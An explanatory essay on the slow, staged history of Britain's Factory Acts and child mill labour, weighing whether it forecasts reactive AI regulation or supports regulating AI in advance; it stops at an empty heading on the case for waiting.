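# Does the slow arrival of the Factory Acts predict reactive AI regulation?

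## What the Factory Acts did and how late they came

The Factory Acts are the British laws that, from 1802 onwards, regulated hours, ages and conditions of work in mills and later in other workplaces. The first large cotton mill went up in 1771, but Parliament paid nobody to enforce a factory law until 1833. Some people read this delay as a forecast that legislators will regulate artificial intelligence (AI) only after it has done damage, as they did with the mills. Others read it as a reason to write AI rules now, because children were harmed during the wait last time. Both readings rely on the law having come decades late, but how late it came depends on which law one means and which starting date one uses.

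### The mills and the children in them

According to Derwent Valley Mills' *Key Sites*, a guide to the surviving buildings, Richard Arkwright and his partners leased a plot at Cromford in Derbyshire in August 1771. The five-storey mill they built there was the first in the world to spin cotton successfully by water power. Because early mills needed water power, they stood beside streams in remote valleys, where owners could find few workers. Many owners turned to pauper apprentices, who were children, often orphans, in the care of a parish under the Poor Law, the system of local poor relief. The parish signed a child over to an employer, who fed and housed the child in return for years of labour. About 20,000 apprentices worked in cotton mills in 1800, according to UK Parliament's *Early factory legislation*.

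Steam power changed which children worked in factories. Hutchins and Harrison (1911), in *A History of Factory Legislation*, date the first engine of James Watt's type in Manchester to 1791 and the general use of such engines to the early 1800s. Steam engines let owners build in towns, where they hired the children of poor families. These children lived at home, so employers did not have to house or feed them. Contemporaries called them "free" children because no apprenticeship contract bound them.

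The hours were long for both groups. Sir Robert Peel, an MP and mill-owner, told a parliamentary committee that seven-year-olds often worked thirteen or fourteen hours a day. Robert Owen, who ran the New Lanark mill in Scotland, said that children commonly started at five or six, and that he had heard of some starting at three or four. An anonymous investigator who described Manchester and the surrounding towns in 1825 found that the working day customarily stretched over fourteen hours. On three or four days a week, the children spent their meal breaks cleaning the machines and ate what they could while dust and cotton fluff fell around them.

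Child labour existed before the mills. Hand-weavers set their own children to work at home, sometimes for fifteen or sixteen hours on a Friday to make up for an idle Monday, and one witness knew of no factory as damp or airless as the weavers' cellars. Hutchins and Harrison doubt that anyone can now say whether the early factories were harder on children than the cottages, because nobody kept the figures. But the crowding in the mills was new, and it let fever spread and let outsiders see what was going on.

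The first public warning came in 1784, when a fever epidemic broke out at a cotton works in Radcliffe, near Manchester. The county magistrates asked a group of local doctors, including Thomas Percival, to investigate. The doctors could not find out how the fever had started, but they were sure that crowding, foul air and "too long-continued labour" had made it worse. They asked for a longer break at noon and an earlier finish for everyone in the mills, and thought this essential for those under fourteen. The magistrates then resolved to refuse parish apprenticeships to any mill that worked children at night or for more than ten hours a day. Hutchins and Harrison know of no earlier attempt by a public body to limit children's hours.

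The doctors had not asked for a statute in 1784, but the writer Thomas Gisborne called for one on night work in a 1794 book. In January 1796 Percival drafted resolutions for the new Manchester Board of Health that proposed appealing to Parliament if other methods failed.

### The Acts of 1802 to 1831

Peel carried the first Act through Parliament in 1802 with little or no opposition. One reason he gave for it was that his own factories were grossly mismanaged and he had no time to set them in order himself.

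The *Factory Act 1802* applied to every mill with three or more apprentices or twenty or more other workers, but most of its clauses protected only apprentices. Apprentices could work at most twelve hours a day, not counting meals, and could not work at night, though the largest mills had until June 1804 to end night work. Owners had to give each apprentice a new suit of clothes every year and lessons in reading, writing and arithmetic, and could put no more than two in a bed. Free workers gained little beyond limewashed walls and fresh air. To enforce the Act, the magistrates of each county chose two unpaid visitors a year, normally a magistrate and a clergyman. An owner who broke the rules risked a fine of £2 to £5, and anyone who obstructed a visitor risked £5 to £10.

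The Act failed in practice, and the visitors, many of whom knew the owners, are usually blamed. A House of Lords committee documented the results in 1819, and the historian Joanna Innes summarises them in *Origins of the Factory Acts*. Magistrates in many counties appointed visitors, but the appointments tailed off, the visitors rarely reported, and more and more owners failed to register their mills. Peel was one of the few who kept registering.

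Lax visitors are only part of the explanation. Hutchins and Harrison found reports from magistrates who went into the mills and tried to correct what they saw. But owners increasingly hired free children, and the visitors had no authority over those children's hours. Diligent professional inspectors would have faced the same obstacle. Within a few years of 1802, the children the Act protected were no longer the main part of the problem.

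Innes thinks the Act still deserves attention because of its effect on later debate. It did nothing for children working in mills in 1810, but reformers could now tell Parliament that it had already accepted factory conditions as its business and only had to decide how far the rules should reach and how to make them work.

Owen drafted the next bill, and Peel took it up in 1815. Owen wanted a minimum age of ten, proved by the baptismal register or other evidence, a limit of ten and a half hours a day for everyone under eighteen, and paid, qualified inspectors. His bill covered cotton, woollen, flax and other mills with twenty or more workers. The Act that Parliament passed in 1819 was weaker on all these points. The minimum age fell to nine, and the daily limit rose to twelve hours and applied only to those under sixteen. The Act covered only cotton mills, and enforcement stayed with the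 magistrates.

Parliament made minor changes in two more Acts. The Act of 1825 shortened the Saturday workday to nine hours and barred mill-owners, their fathers and their sons from hearing complaints as magistrates. The Act of 1831 barred their brothers as well, extended the twelve-hour limit to everyone under eighteen and banned night work for anyone under twenty-one. The two Acts also cut the time allowed for making a complaint, first from three months to two and then to three weeks. Hutchins and Harrison repeat the historian Spencer Walpole's calculation that it took twenty-five years of legislation to limit a child of nine to a 69-hour week, and only in cotton mills.

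### The Acts of 1833 to 1878

Innes notes that most recent historians of the subject begin with 1833. The *Factories Act 1833* covered wool, flax, hemp and silk mills as well as cotton mills, if they were powered by water, steam or other mechanical means, but it did not cover lace. From January 1834, children under nine could not work in these mills, except in silk mills. Children aged nine to twelve could work at most nine hours a day (some summaries say eight) and 48 hours a week, a limit that Parliament phased in by age over thirty months. Everyone else under eighteen could work up to twelve hours a day and 69 hours a week, but not at night.

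In section 17 of the 1833 Act, Parliament conceded that owners had evaded the earlier laws, partly because there were no "proper Visitors or Officers" whose special duty was to enforce them. The Act created a factory inspectorate of four paid central government officials. An inspector could enter a working mill at any hour, question people under oath, issue binding rules and hear cases himself. According to UK Parliament's *The 1833 Factory Act*, there were about 4,000 mills, or about 1,000 for each inspector. Owners widely evaded the Act in its early days.

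The inspectors' working conditions also hindered enforcement. Cawood (2020), in *Corruption and the Public Service Ethos in Mid-Victorian Administration*, reports that inspectors earned £1,000 a year but at first had to pay for their own travel out of it. They also had to fight for stationery, and they routinely dined and stayed with the mill-owners. Leonard Horner, the best known of the four inspectors, had five deputies by the end of 1836, two of whom received official cautions in 1837 for refusing to carry out his instructions. The Act gave deputies no right to enter the parts of a mill where manufacturing went on. In Cawood's judgement, ministers were reluctant to pass the Act and not especially keen to enforce it.

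Parliament repaired some of these faults eleven years later. Under the *Factories Act 1844*, inspectors lost their power to act as magistrates and most of their power to make rules. In exchange they got an office in London, the right to choose the surgeons who certified children's ages, and sub-inspectors who could enter every part of a factory. The Act also required owners to fence dangerous machinery and extended the twelve-hour limit to women, according to UK Parliament's *Later factory legislation*. Spartacus Educational's *1844 Factory Act* quotes R. W. Cooke-Taylor, a factory inspector, on the new half-time system, under which children between eight and thirteen could work six and a half hours a day, in the morning or the afternoon but not both. This shortened children's working day, but the Act also lowered the minimum age from nine to eight.

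In 1847, Parliament granted women and young people the ten-hour day, the reform movement's main demand. Mill owners got around it by moving these workers in and out of the mill in relays across a longer day, so an inspector could hardly prove how long any one of them had worked. Parliament responded in 1850 with a fixed "normal day", which it extended to children in 1853. In exchange, the limit rose to ten and a half hours, and the ten-hour day did not return until 1874, according to the dates in MyLearning's *Worsted Textiles in Bradford*.

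All of this concerned textiles. Parliament added trades close to textiles, such as print works, bleaching, dyeing and lace, between 1845 and 1861, and potteries and a few other industries in 1864. Two Acts of 1867 went much further. One covered factories with more than fifty workers and the other covered smaller workshops, as The Peel Web's *Factory Legislation 1802-1878* sets out. Parliament left the inspection of workshops to local authorities, much as it had relied on prominent local people to enforce the first Act nearly seventy years earlier. The local authorities failed to do it, and in 1871 Parliament gave the job to the factory inspectors. The Factory and Workshop Act 1878 then put textile factories, other factories, workshops and workshops in private homes under one code, and banned work for children under ten.

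### How long the delay was

The best starting points for measuring the delay are the technology's introduction at Cromford in 1771 and the first public warning, from Manchester doctors in 1784.

| Milestone | Year | Years after Cromford (1771) | Years after the fever report (1784) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First law | 1802 | 31 | 18 |
| Paid inspectors | 1833 | 62 | 49 |
| Ten-hour law | 1847 | 76 | 63 |
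| Most workplaces covered | 1878 | 107 | 94 |

These totals combine three kinds of delay. Legislative lag is the time from the first public warning of a harm to the first law against it. For the mills, this was eighteen years, from 1784 to 1802. Enforcement lag is the time from that law to the first one that officials have the means to enforce. This was thirty-one years, from 1802 to 1833. Coverage lag is the time from the first enforceable law in one industry to a law that covers most workplaces with the same harm. This took another forty-five years, to 1878.

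So Parliament was much slower to enforce factory laws than to pass them. Percival and his colleague John Ferriar had already urged strict inspection of factories in the 1790s, and Owen wrote paid inspectors into his bill, but Parliament passed the Acts of 1819, 1825 and 1831 without them.

The economic historians Carolyn Tuttle and Simone Wegge, in a 2015 paper that the blogger DBx quotes in *Quotation of the Day…*, count the ten-hour law of 1847 as the first enforceable one. That dating lengthens the enforcement lag to forty-five years and shortens the coverage lag to thirty-one. It is defensible, because there were only four inspectors for 4,000 mills and their deputies could not enter the working rooms until 1844. Still, the creation in 1833 of salaried inspectors with the power to impose penalties was a break with everything before it.

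The end point is also disputable. Sidney Webb, in his 1910 preface to Hutchins and Harrison's book, thought London's cheap clothing and furniture trades closely paralleled the Lancashire cotton trade of 1802. The starting point is just as uncertain. One writer complained in 1732 that parish officers ruined children by handing them to "any sorry masters". The lag from that complaint to the 1802 Act is seventy years, but it is only eight if counted from Gisborne's call for a statute in 1794. Any claim that the factory laws came decades late should therefore give its start and end dates.

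### Whether the first Act was reactive

A rule is reactive if it becomes binding only after the harm it addresses has occurred on a large scale, and anticipatory if it becomes binding before then. The later Factory Acts were clearly reactive. Webb wrote that each successive statute "aimed at remedying a single ascertained evil", and volumes of official evidence had documented the evils of 1833 and 1867 by the time Parliament acted.

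The Act of 1802 is harder to classify. As a rule about apprentices it was plainly reactive, since some 20,000 of them were already in the cotton mills and eighteen years had passed since the Radcliffe fever. But Landau (2002), in *Law, Crime and English Society, 1660–1830*, the volume that contains Innes's study, stresses that the Act grew out of long discussion and Lancashire magistrates' earlier experiments with the terms of apprenticeship, and was not a panicked response to an emergency.

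A limit on every child's hours in 1802 would have come before most of the harm to free children, because steam mills had not yet spread through the towns. In the House of Commons, a member named Newton proposed extending that year's bill to all factories and everyone who worked in them. His opponents replied that a bill about the education of apprentices could not sensibly apply to free workers, who might leave their employer within a week. The proposal failed, and free children had no limit on their hours until 1819.

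The best candidate for an anticipatory rule is an older and much smaller measure, the magistrates' ten-hour resolution, which followed directly from the fever inquiry of 1784. Cunningham, in *The Industrial Revolution*, places that inquiry before the cotton industry's great expansion. But the resolution was a local policy on apprenticeships, and it did not protect children who walked to the mill from home.

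## The argument that AI rules will also come late

The forecast that AI rules will follow damage, as the Factory Acts did, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Britain's enforceable factory laws came decades after the mills had begun to harm children on a large scale.
2. Certain causes produced that delay.
3. The same causes act on AI.
4. So enforceable AI rules will come only after AI has done damage on a large scale.

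The dates of the Acts confirm the first premise. The argument depends on the other two, because one case cannot show how long laws usually take, and this case was not chosen at random. People bring up the Factory Acts partly because they were slow. Knowing only that cotton mills ran for sixty-two years without paid inspectors gives no basis for guessing how long the next industry will run without them. But if the mill owners' lobbying kept inspectors away, then an industry with similar influence will probably keep them away too, and an industry without it will not.

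Writers on AI tend to make this argument loosely. Jassem (2026), in the newspaper column *Why the hubbub about AI is nothing new*, presents AI as the latest of many technologies to develop faster than the law. Teague (2026), in *AI Development Requires AI Regulation*, comes closer to a forecast. Teague argues that industrialisation blighted millions of lives until people demanded protection, and that AI could be worse. But Teague dates that demand to the mid-20th century, which fits the growth of the welfare state better than the regulation of mills. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, warns that robots running on general AI models may spread faster than governments can respond. But Liu's historical cases are Tsarist Russia and Weimar Germany, which Liu calls "illustrative rather than predictive".

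The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson also draw a lesson for AI from the cotton industry, but it is about pay. According to MIT's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work*, a summary of their research, handloom weavers earned about twice as much as factory workers in 1806 and 25% less by 1820, after the power loom had spread. Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that workers share in the gains from a technology only if it creates new work for them and they have enough power to claim those gains. Their conclusion is relevant to the second premise, because workers without power also struggle to get laws passed, but it is not a forecast about AI law.

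### Why the factory laws were slow

The children in the mills could not vote, and neither could most of their parents, even after the Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to more of the middle class. This must have made their complaints easier to ignore. But Parliament created the factory inspectorate in 1833 and granted the ten-hour day in 1847, before it gave the vote to large numbers of urban working men in 1867. The lack of a vote may therefore explain the laws' weakness better than their timing.

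There is clearer evidence of the mill owners' resistance. *The Capture, Release and Recapture of Occupational Health and Safety* (Arthur, 2018) describes how their protests against Robert Owen's bill of 1815 led to a House of Commons committee, which heard 47 witnesses, including 29 manufacturers and only eight medical men. The Commons eventually passed the bill by 91 votes to 26, but a Lords committee then delayed it again. In 1825 the MP John Cam Hobhouse asked for an eleven-hour day and had to settle for twelve.

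Mill owners feared losing orders to other British mills if they cut hours alone, and to foreign mills if Parliament cut everyone's hours. Parliament took these fears seriously. The economic historian Clark Nardinelli points out in *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (1980) that Parliament exempted silk, the textile industry with the largest proportion of child workers, from most of the child labour rules.

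Many politicians also believed that the state should not interfere in contracts between masters and workers. In the Commons debate of April 1818, Lord Lascelles warned that if MPs regulated labour once, they would find it "difficult to find out when to stop". Sir Robert Peel replied that they had already regulated it in 1802, and the bill's supporters thought it absurd to call a child a free labourer. The principle may have mattered less than it seems from the speeches. Arthur cites Kenneth Walker's finding that leading economists wrote very little against limits on child labour before 1840. The historian Asa Briggs thought the talk of principle partly concealed an admission that the government did not know how to manage modern industry.

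Disputes over evidence also delayed factory legislation. In 1832 Michael Sadler, the MP behind a ten-hour bill, chaired a select committee that reported appalling conditions in the mills. But History of English Society (2017), a history blog, notes that his parliamentary allies dominated the committee, and Nardinelli cites an account of witnesses being coached before they testified. Even Friedrich Engels, a critic of the mill owners, rejected the report as too biased. Sadler lost his seat that December, and when Lord Ashley took up the bill, opponents secured a royal commission to gather the evidence again. In an essay on Mises Daily, W. H. Hutt later used the commission's evidence to attack Sadler's.

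The Factory Commission of 1833 nevertheless recommended limits on children's hours and inspectors to enforce them, and Parliament acted within months. The second inquiry therefore delayed the reformers by about a year. Owen's bill had earlier spent four years in Parliament, much of that time in committees. Together, these disputes over evidence account for only about five of the forty-nine years between the fever report of 1784 and the 1833 Act.

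The lack of officials probably mattered more, because it tended to perpetuate itself. Without inspectors, nobody had the job of documenting how owners evaded the law, so Parliament had less reason to pay for inspectors. Once there were inspectors, the record grew quickly. According to *Factory Act Legislation*, an old history, the inspectors' reports for 1835 showed that courts had convicted one in eleven mill owners, even though many local magistrates had ties to the trade.

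### MacDonagh's model and Parris's reply

In *The Nineteenth-Century Revolution in Government* (1958), the historian Oliver MacDonagh turned this process into a general model in which the British state grew through a sequence of steps that nobody had planned. In Heesom's summary, in *The Coal Mines Act of 1842, Social Reform, and Social Control*, the sequence begins when someone exposes a social evil, preferably in sensational terms. Parliament passes a law, which leaves the evil largely untouched, and then appoints officers to enforce it. The officers find out how people evade the law and ask for more powers. In time, they begin to investigate problems systematically instead of waiting for the next scandal.

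The rules on proving a child's age fit the model well. Parliament set a minimum age for cotton mills in 1819, but parents and owners lied about ages. In 1825 it required a statement of age countersigned by the parents, and in 1831 it made parents liable to a £5 penalty for a false one. Fraud continued, so the 1833 Act required a surgeon's certificate. Some surgeons turned out to be unqualified or dishonest, and in 1844 Parliament put the surgeons under the inspectors' control.

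If AI followed the same course, the first AI laws would respond to a scandal and achieve little, and later ones would improve as officials learned from the failures. But MacDonagh warned that events rarely follow the model exactly. Parris (1960), in a reply also called *The Nineteenth-Century Revolution in Government*, objected that MacDonagh overlooked "the unconscious influence of ideas". Parris was thinking mainly of the followers of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who wanted expert officials to administer reformed laws. One of them, Edwin Chadwick, sat on the Factory Commission and helped to design the inspectorate.

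This disagreement matters for the forecast. If countries appoint inspectors only after weak laws have failed to stop abuses, they can hardly avoid those failures. If ideas can also lead countries to appoint inspectors, a legislature that already knows about inspectors could include them in its first law.

### Marvel's rival account

The economist Howard Marvel argued in *Factory Regulation* (1977) that large textile manufacturers wanted the 1833 Act because it would hurt their smaller competitors. *Bootleggers, Baptists, and Child Labor* (2020), a blog post by Jane Takes On History, explains his reasoning. The Reform Act had brought more manufacturers into Parliament. Their large mills ran on steam, while many smaller ones ran on water and stopped whenever the river flooded or ran dry. The owners of water mills wanted children to work long hours afterwards to make up the lost time, so a limit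 on hours would cost them more.

Other evidence supports part of this. Nardinelli reports that in 1835 the proportion of children was 50% to 200% higher in water-powered mills than in steam-powered ones. Opponents of Sadler's bill had complained that it would burden small rural mills, whereas the larger factories had already made the changes it required. Marvel found that inspectors penalised small mills disproportionately, though he was not sure whether the inspectors favoured large mills or small mills broke the law more often.

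None of this proves why manufacturers accepted the 1833 Act. They may have done so chiefly because it was milder than Ashley's ten-hour bill, and The Peel Web calls it a compromise that bitterly disappointed the ten-hour campaigners. But if Marvel is even partly right, the second premise needs revising, because business interests both delayed factory law and helped bring it about. The timing would then have depended on when powerful firms stood to gain from a rule as well as on how much harm had accumulated.

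### Prussia, France and the steam boilers

Prussia limited child labour in factories in 1839, and France did so in 1841. Both governments could study the British inquiries and see that Britain had needed paid inspectors. If ignorance had been the main cause of Britain's enforcement lag, Prussia and France should have avoided a similar lag.

Prussia and France were also slow to set up factory inspection. Prussia left enforcement to local authorities, first provided for factory inspectors in 1853, and had them everywhere only after a German law of 1878. France relied on unpaid volunteers until 1874, thirty-three years after its first law, while Britain had taken thirty-one years to make the same change. The French case is good evidence for the forecast that AI rules will also come late, because it suggests that a government can know how to enforce a law and still delay doing so for a generation.

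British steam boilers show how much the lag can vary for a single technology. Parliament regulated safety on trains in 1840 and on passenger steamships in 1851, but did nothing about boilers in factories until 1882 (Bartrip, *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*). Recorded boiler explosions killed 209 people in the 1840s and 710 in the 1860s. Between 1863 and 1868, they caused more deaths than there were passenger deaths on the whole railway network. The technical press was covering the explosions extensively by the 1850s.

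The existing factory inspectors had no authority over boilers, and in the 1860s the Home Office and the Board of Trade each tried to leave the problem to the other. Industry already had its own inspectors. In 1855 the engineer William Fairbairn had founded a Manchester association that inspected members' boilers for a fee. He wanted to make boilers safer and to remove "any pretence for Government inspection".

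The private inspectors did careful work, but they could not force anyone to use them or to shut down a dangerous boiler. By 1870 they covered fewer than 20,000 of at least 100,000 boilers. MPs introduced bills for compulsory inspection in 1869 and 1870, but the inspection companies opposed them and both failed. A select committee, whose chairman belonged to the Manchester association's committee, then rejected compulsory inspection. The Act of 1882 only required owners to report explosions and gave the Board of Trade the power to investigate them. Deaths had already fallen from their peak by then.

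Bartrip uses the boilers to criticise MacDonagh, who thought that reform came once an evil had become intolerable. If a society tolerates 710 deaths in a decade, a defender of MacDonagh's model can reply that the deaths were not yet intolerable, so no case could refute it. The forecast that AI rules will come once the damage is large enough has the same problem unless someone says in advance how large that is.

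### How far the same causes act on AI

Most adults harmed by AI in a democracy can vote, so the best-known cause of the delay in factory legislation is much weaker today. Teague links public resistance to AI and its data centres to a widespread belief that regulation is inadequate. But many people who use an AI system or lose work to it can't vote for the government with the most power over the company that made it, because they live in another country.

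Governments now also have regulators, courts and statistical offices that the Manchester doctors of 1784 lacked. Liu lists European laws on AI and machinery that already bind companies, alongside voluntary standards. But the boiler case shows that officials' powers matter as well as their number. Liu finds that none of these laws or standards requires regular public reports on where companies deploy AI-driven robots and which tasks the robots take over. Teague adds that the US government and many states are dismantling older regulation.

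A fast press can now spread the first public warning to millions of people in a day. It helps less with the steps after the warning, since decades of press coverage did not get the boilers inspected.

The parallel is strongest in competition. An AI company that holds back a model for more testing gives its rivals time to catch up, just as a mill owner who sent the children home early lost output to other mills. A national law solves this problem between companies in one country, but legislators still worry about companies abroad. Britain's mill owners raised the same concern about foreign competitors, and the stakes are higher for AI because governments also see it as a source of military power.

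Disputes about AI may be harder to settle with evidence than disputes about mills were. Sadler and his opponents were arguing about children whom a commissioner could visit. Some of the gravest fears about AI concern systems that do not exist yet, so no commission can inspect them. Even present effects are hard to measure. Liu gives the example of a warehouse where robots take over moving the goods while people still pick and pack them. Employment statistics would show the same jobs as before, although the work had changed.

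Expertise is scarce too. The people who best understand the most capable models mostly work for the companies that build them. Similarly, many of the people who understood boilers worked for the firms that insured them. A government that leaves inspection to such experts gets their knowledge, but it may also adopt their views on whether the state should inspect anything.

The third premise is therefore only half true, and the forecast is more convincing about late enforcement than about late legislation. Voters and existing institutions make a long wait for a first law less likely than it was in 1784. But competition and scarce expertise still hinder strong enforcement, and the Prussian and French cases suggest that governments put off enforcement even when they know it is needed.

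### Company leaders who ask for rules

Some leaders of AI companies are asking for binding rules, which seems to contradict the forecast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation for companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He also wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause.

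David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry bends regulation to serve itself. Sacks's charge resembles Marvel's account of 1833, in which large firms supported a humane law because it would cost their competitors more.

The comparison fits only in part. The large mills in Marvel's account could bear the 1833 Act because they depended less on child labour, which it restricted. Amodei's plan restricts the building of frontier models, which is Anthropic's own business, and a compulsory wait would hurt the leading company more than one that was far behind. But assessments and outside tests require money and staff, which a large company can provide more easily than a new one trying to reach the frontier. Researchers can test the charge the way Marvel tested his theory, by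 seeing which firms bear the costs and penalties once a law is in force.

A law that companies support out of self-interest can still protect people. Whatever the large manufacturers wanted in 1833, the inspectors appointed under that year's Act pressed for stricter laws for decades. And if big companies do gain from AI rules, those rules could arrive before the damage. Fairbairn's association is a reason for caution, though. It also offered expert inspection and a sincere concern for safety, and Bartrip concludes that it almost certainly delayed government action. But Fairbairn wanted to keep inspection in private hands, while Amodei is asking for a law.

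### Whether speed shortens the lag

AI spreads faster than cotton mills did, which could shorten the lag. Harm that builds up over two years is easier to notice than harm over thirty, and software leaves records that mills did not. A legislature can also copy another country's law in months.

But a short lag can do more damage than a long one if the technology grows fast enough. Suppose the number of people exposed to a harm doubles every ten years. After a thirty-year lag, eight times as many people are exposed as at the start. If the number doubles every year instead, a five-year lag multiplies it by thirty-two. These rates are invented, but they show that the length of a lag is a poor measure unless we also know how quickly exposure doubles.

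Rapid change can also make a law obsolete before it takes effect. The 1802 Act protected apprentices just as owners were turning to free children, a shift that took years. Liu expects improvements in AI-driven robots to spread through software updates once the machines are in place, so a similar shift could happen much faster. But Liu notes that buying, certifying and installing robots takes time, so regulators may have longer to prepare for warehouse robots than for software that a company can release to everyone at once.

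## The argument for regulating AI before the harm

A legislature that reacts too slowly could act first instead. People who want AI rules in advance can also appeal to the factory laws, and their argument runs like this:

1. While Britain waited for enforceable factory laws, the mills cost children their health and sometimes their lives.
2. Earlier laws would have prevented much of that harm.
3. AI could do as much harm, or harm that is harder to reverse.
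4. So governments should make AI rules binding before the harm occurs on a large scale.

Advocates of early action rarely spell out what should be done. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a statement by economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates. In the text that Fortune (2026) printed, the signatories warn of an economic transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame". They want economists, policymakers and technology leaders to "act now" to study the effects and build guardrails, but they don't specify the guardrails. The only risk they name is large-scale job displacement.

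Daron Acemoglu similarly writes, in a passage that appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy*, that we "urgently need to pay greater attention" to what disruptive innovation could do to social and democratic institutions. Lindsey (2026) comes closer to the full argument in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, comparing SB 1047, an AI bill that California's governor vetoed, with older laws on steamboats, food and road vehicles. Lindsey wants a system in which "safety is demonstrated before harm occurs".

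Nobody kept the figures needed to quantify the first premise, but the Radcliffe fever and the fourteen-hour days make it hard to doubt. The second premise is easier to test because historians have counted the children.

### Whether child labour fell without the law

Earlier laws would have prevented little if child labour was already disappearing. Clark Nardinelli argued in *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* that technology and rising incomes did more than legislation to reduce it. As mills moved from water to steam power and spinning machines became more automatic, owners needed proportionally fewer children. Better-paid parents also relied less on a child's wage.

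His figures come from the factory inspectors' reports. *Child labour and industrialization* (You and Tertzakian, 2025) repeats them, then disputes them. The number of children under 13 in textile factories fell from 56,000 in 1835 to 33,000 in 1838. Their share of the workforce fell from 15.9% to 7.9% over the same period, and to 6.8% by 1850.

But Nardinelli notes that inspectors began to enforce the 1833 Act only after the count of 1835. The steep fall in his figures therefore came in the first three years of enforcement, when an effective law would have produced it. Some of the fall may also have come from parents passing off younger children as thirteen, which let the children work longer hours and removed them from the count of under-13s.

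The case that child labour fell without the law therefore depends on what happened before 1835. *Child Labor and the Division of Labor in the Early English Cotton Mills* (Galbi, 1997) compares local surveys from 1816–19 with the figures for 1835. The share of cotton workers under eighteen fell from 47% to 39% in Manchester, from 58% to 36% in Stockport and from 65% to 47% in Preston. These figures include workers as old as seventeen, so we can't work out from them how many were under 13. Galbi also cites a 1788 survey in which "children" made up two-thirds of the workers on powered equipment in 143 water mills, but the survey doesn't define "children" by age.

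Galbi argues that the early mills hired children because adults without factory experience were relatively unproductive there, as they weren't used to regular attendance and close supervision. As the children grew up, they became trained adults whom other mills could hire. In a sample of Manchester and Stockport mills from 1818–19, about half the workers had started before they were ten, and fewer than 8% had started at twenty-one or older. If Galbi is right, the share of young workers did fall without an effective law, but only because thousands of children had already worked in the mills.

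The number of young workers can also grow while their share of the workforce falls. Galbi estimates that Manchester's cotton factory workforce grew 4.9% a year between 1815 and 1841. At that rate, the number of workers under eighteen would have nearly doubled between 1818 and 1835, even though their share fell by eight percentage points.

### The records of two cotton firms

You and Tertzakian checked the official numbers against the records of two cotton firms, Quarry Bank Mill in Cheshire and the Strutt family's mills in Derbyshire. From 1844, mills had to keep age certificates and school attendance records for their half-timers, the children aged eight to twelve who combined work with school. You and Tertzakian looked for these children in the census of March 1851 and found 184. The census recorded only 116 of them as working in cotton. It listed nearly all the others as "scholars", so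 it missed about a third of these child workers. Families were most likely to leave out the work of a younger child.

If the census missed a third of the children in cotton everywhere, about 58,000 children under 13 worked in textiles in England and Wales in 1851. If it missed the same share in wool, silk and the other textile trades, the figure is 72,000. You and Tertzakian compare these estimates with Nardinelli's 33,000 for 1838 and conclude that the sharp fall in child labour after the 1833 Act never happened.

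That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the inspectors counted children in factories, whereas the census recorded textile occupations, which people also followed at home and in small workshops. Even uncorrected, the census figures imply about 48,000 children in textiles, so more than half of the gap between 33,000 and 58,000 does not come from children the census missed. The industry's growth over thirteen years may also explain some of the gap.

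The Strutts' own staff counts are better evidence, because they cover the same mills year after year. Children under 13 made up 17.9% of the workforce in March 1838, 22.0% in 1841 and 11.5% in 1844. The Factory Act of 1844 can't explain the drop, because Parliament passed it that June. The number of children stayed roughly stable from 1845 to 1860, and the largest fall came after 1860.

New machinery did not simply replace children either. As the mill at Quarry Bank grew, its owners moved children to other tasks. In 1851, none worked in the rooms with the most mature spinning machines, where threads now broke less often, but sixteen worked in winding, eleven in another kind of spinning and nine in carding, which prepares the fibres for spinning.

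Both firms were unusually large and technically advanced. You and Tertzakian suggest that such firms could more easily pay for the schooling the law required, which fits Howard Marvel's claim that the 1833 Act hurt small mills most. Smaller mills may have dismissed their child workers while the Strutts kept theirs. The staff counts also begin in 1838, too late to test the decline Galbi describes or to cover the first years of enforcement.

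Still, the two firms' records count against both sides. These mills were modern and still employed children, so waiting for technology to end child labour there would have taken a long time. But they also still employed children eighteen years after Parliament had passed an enforceable law, so the same law passed in 1802 might have removed few children from the mills.

The Acts could still have done children a lot of good, because they mainly regulated hours, and from 1844 half-timers also had to spend three hours a day in school. A mill could employ as many children as before and harm each of them less. These historians' head counts don't measure hours, injuries or illness, so they probably understate what the law achieved.

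An earlier factory law would also have missed most working children. Even after You and Tertzakian's correction for cotton, the industry employed only a tenth of the children aged eight to twelve with an occupation in 1851, while agriculture employed more than a quarter. A strict ban in the mills might have pushed children into farm work or home workshops, where no inspector went. The second premise is therefore believable for the hours and health of mill children, if someone enforced the law, but not for child labour as a whole.

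### The Collingridge dilemma

The third premise, that AI harms could be as bad or harder to reverse, is true of only some harms. Parliament could shorten the working day in every mill, and inspectors could find the mills. A company that publishes the weights of an AI model, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, can't recall the copies that people have downloaded. But a bank that uses AI to refuse loans unfairly can review the decisions and pay compensation. The argument for regulating first is much stronger for the release of a dangerous model than for loan software.

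The drawback of acting first is that legislators know least at the start. This is half of the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, governments can steer it easily but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, people and businesses depend on the technology and changing it has become expensive.

The mills went through both stages. In 1784, the Lancashire magistrates could impose their ten-hour limit simply by withholding apprentices, but they could hardly have known that owners would later hire free children. By 1833, Parliament had ample evidence about those children, but it faced a large and powerful industry.

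Economic Innovation Group's *AI* applies the first half of the dilemma to "so-so" AI, which replaces workers without raising productivity much. Policymakers might want to discourage it, but they can't know whether today's so-so product will lead to a later one that increases demand for labour.

This is a fair warning, but a government that leaves a product alone also can't know whether it will lead to something dangerous. Uncertainty makes it more important that mistakes be easy to correct, but it isn't by itself a reason to wait or to act. A rule that companies must report accidents is easy to repeal if the accidents never come, and if they do come, the government can use the reports to decide what to regulate. A ban on a whole kind of research is harder to justify this way, since nobody can easily recover the years of lost work.

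### The case for waiting

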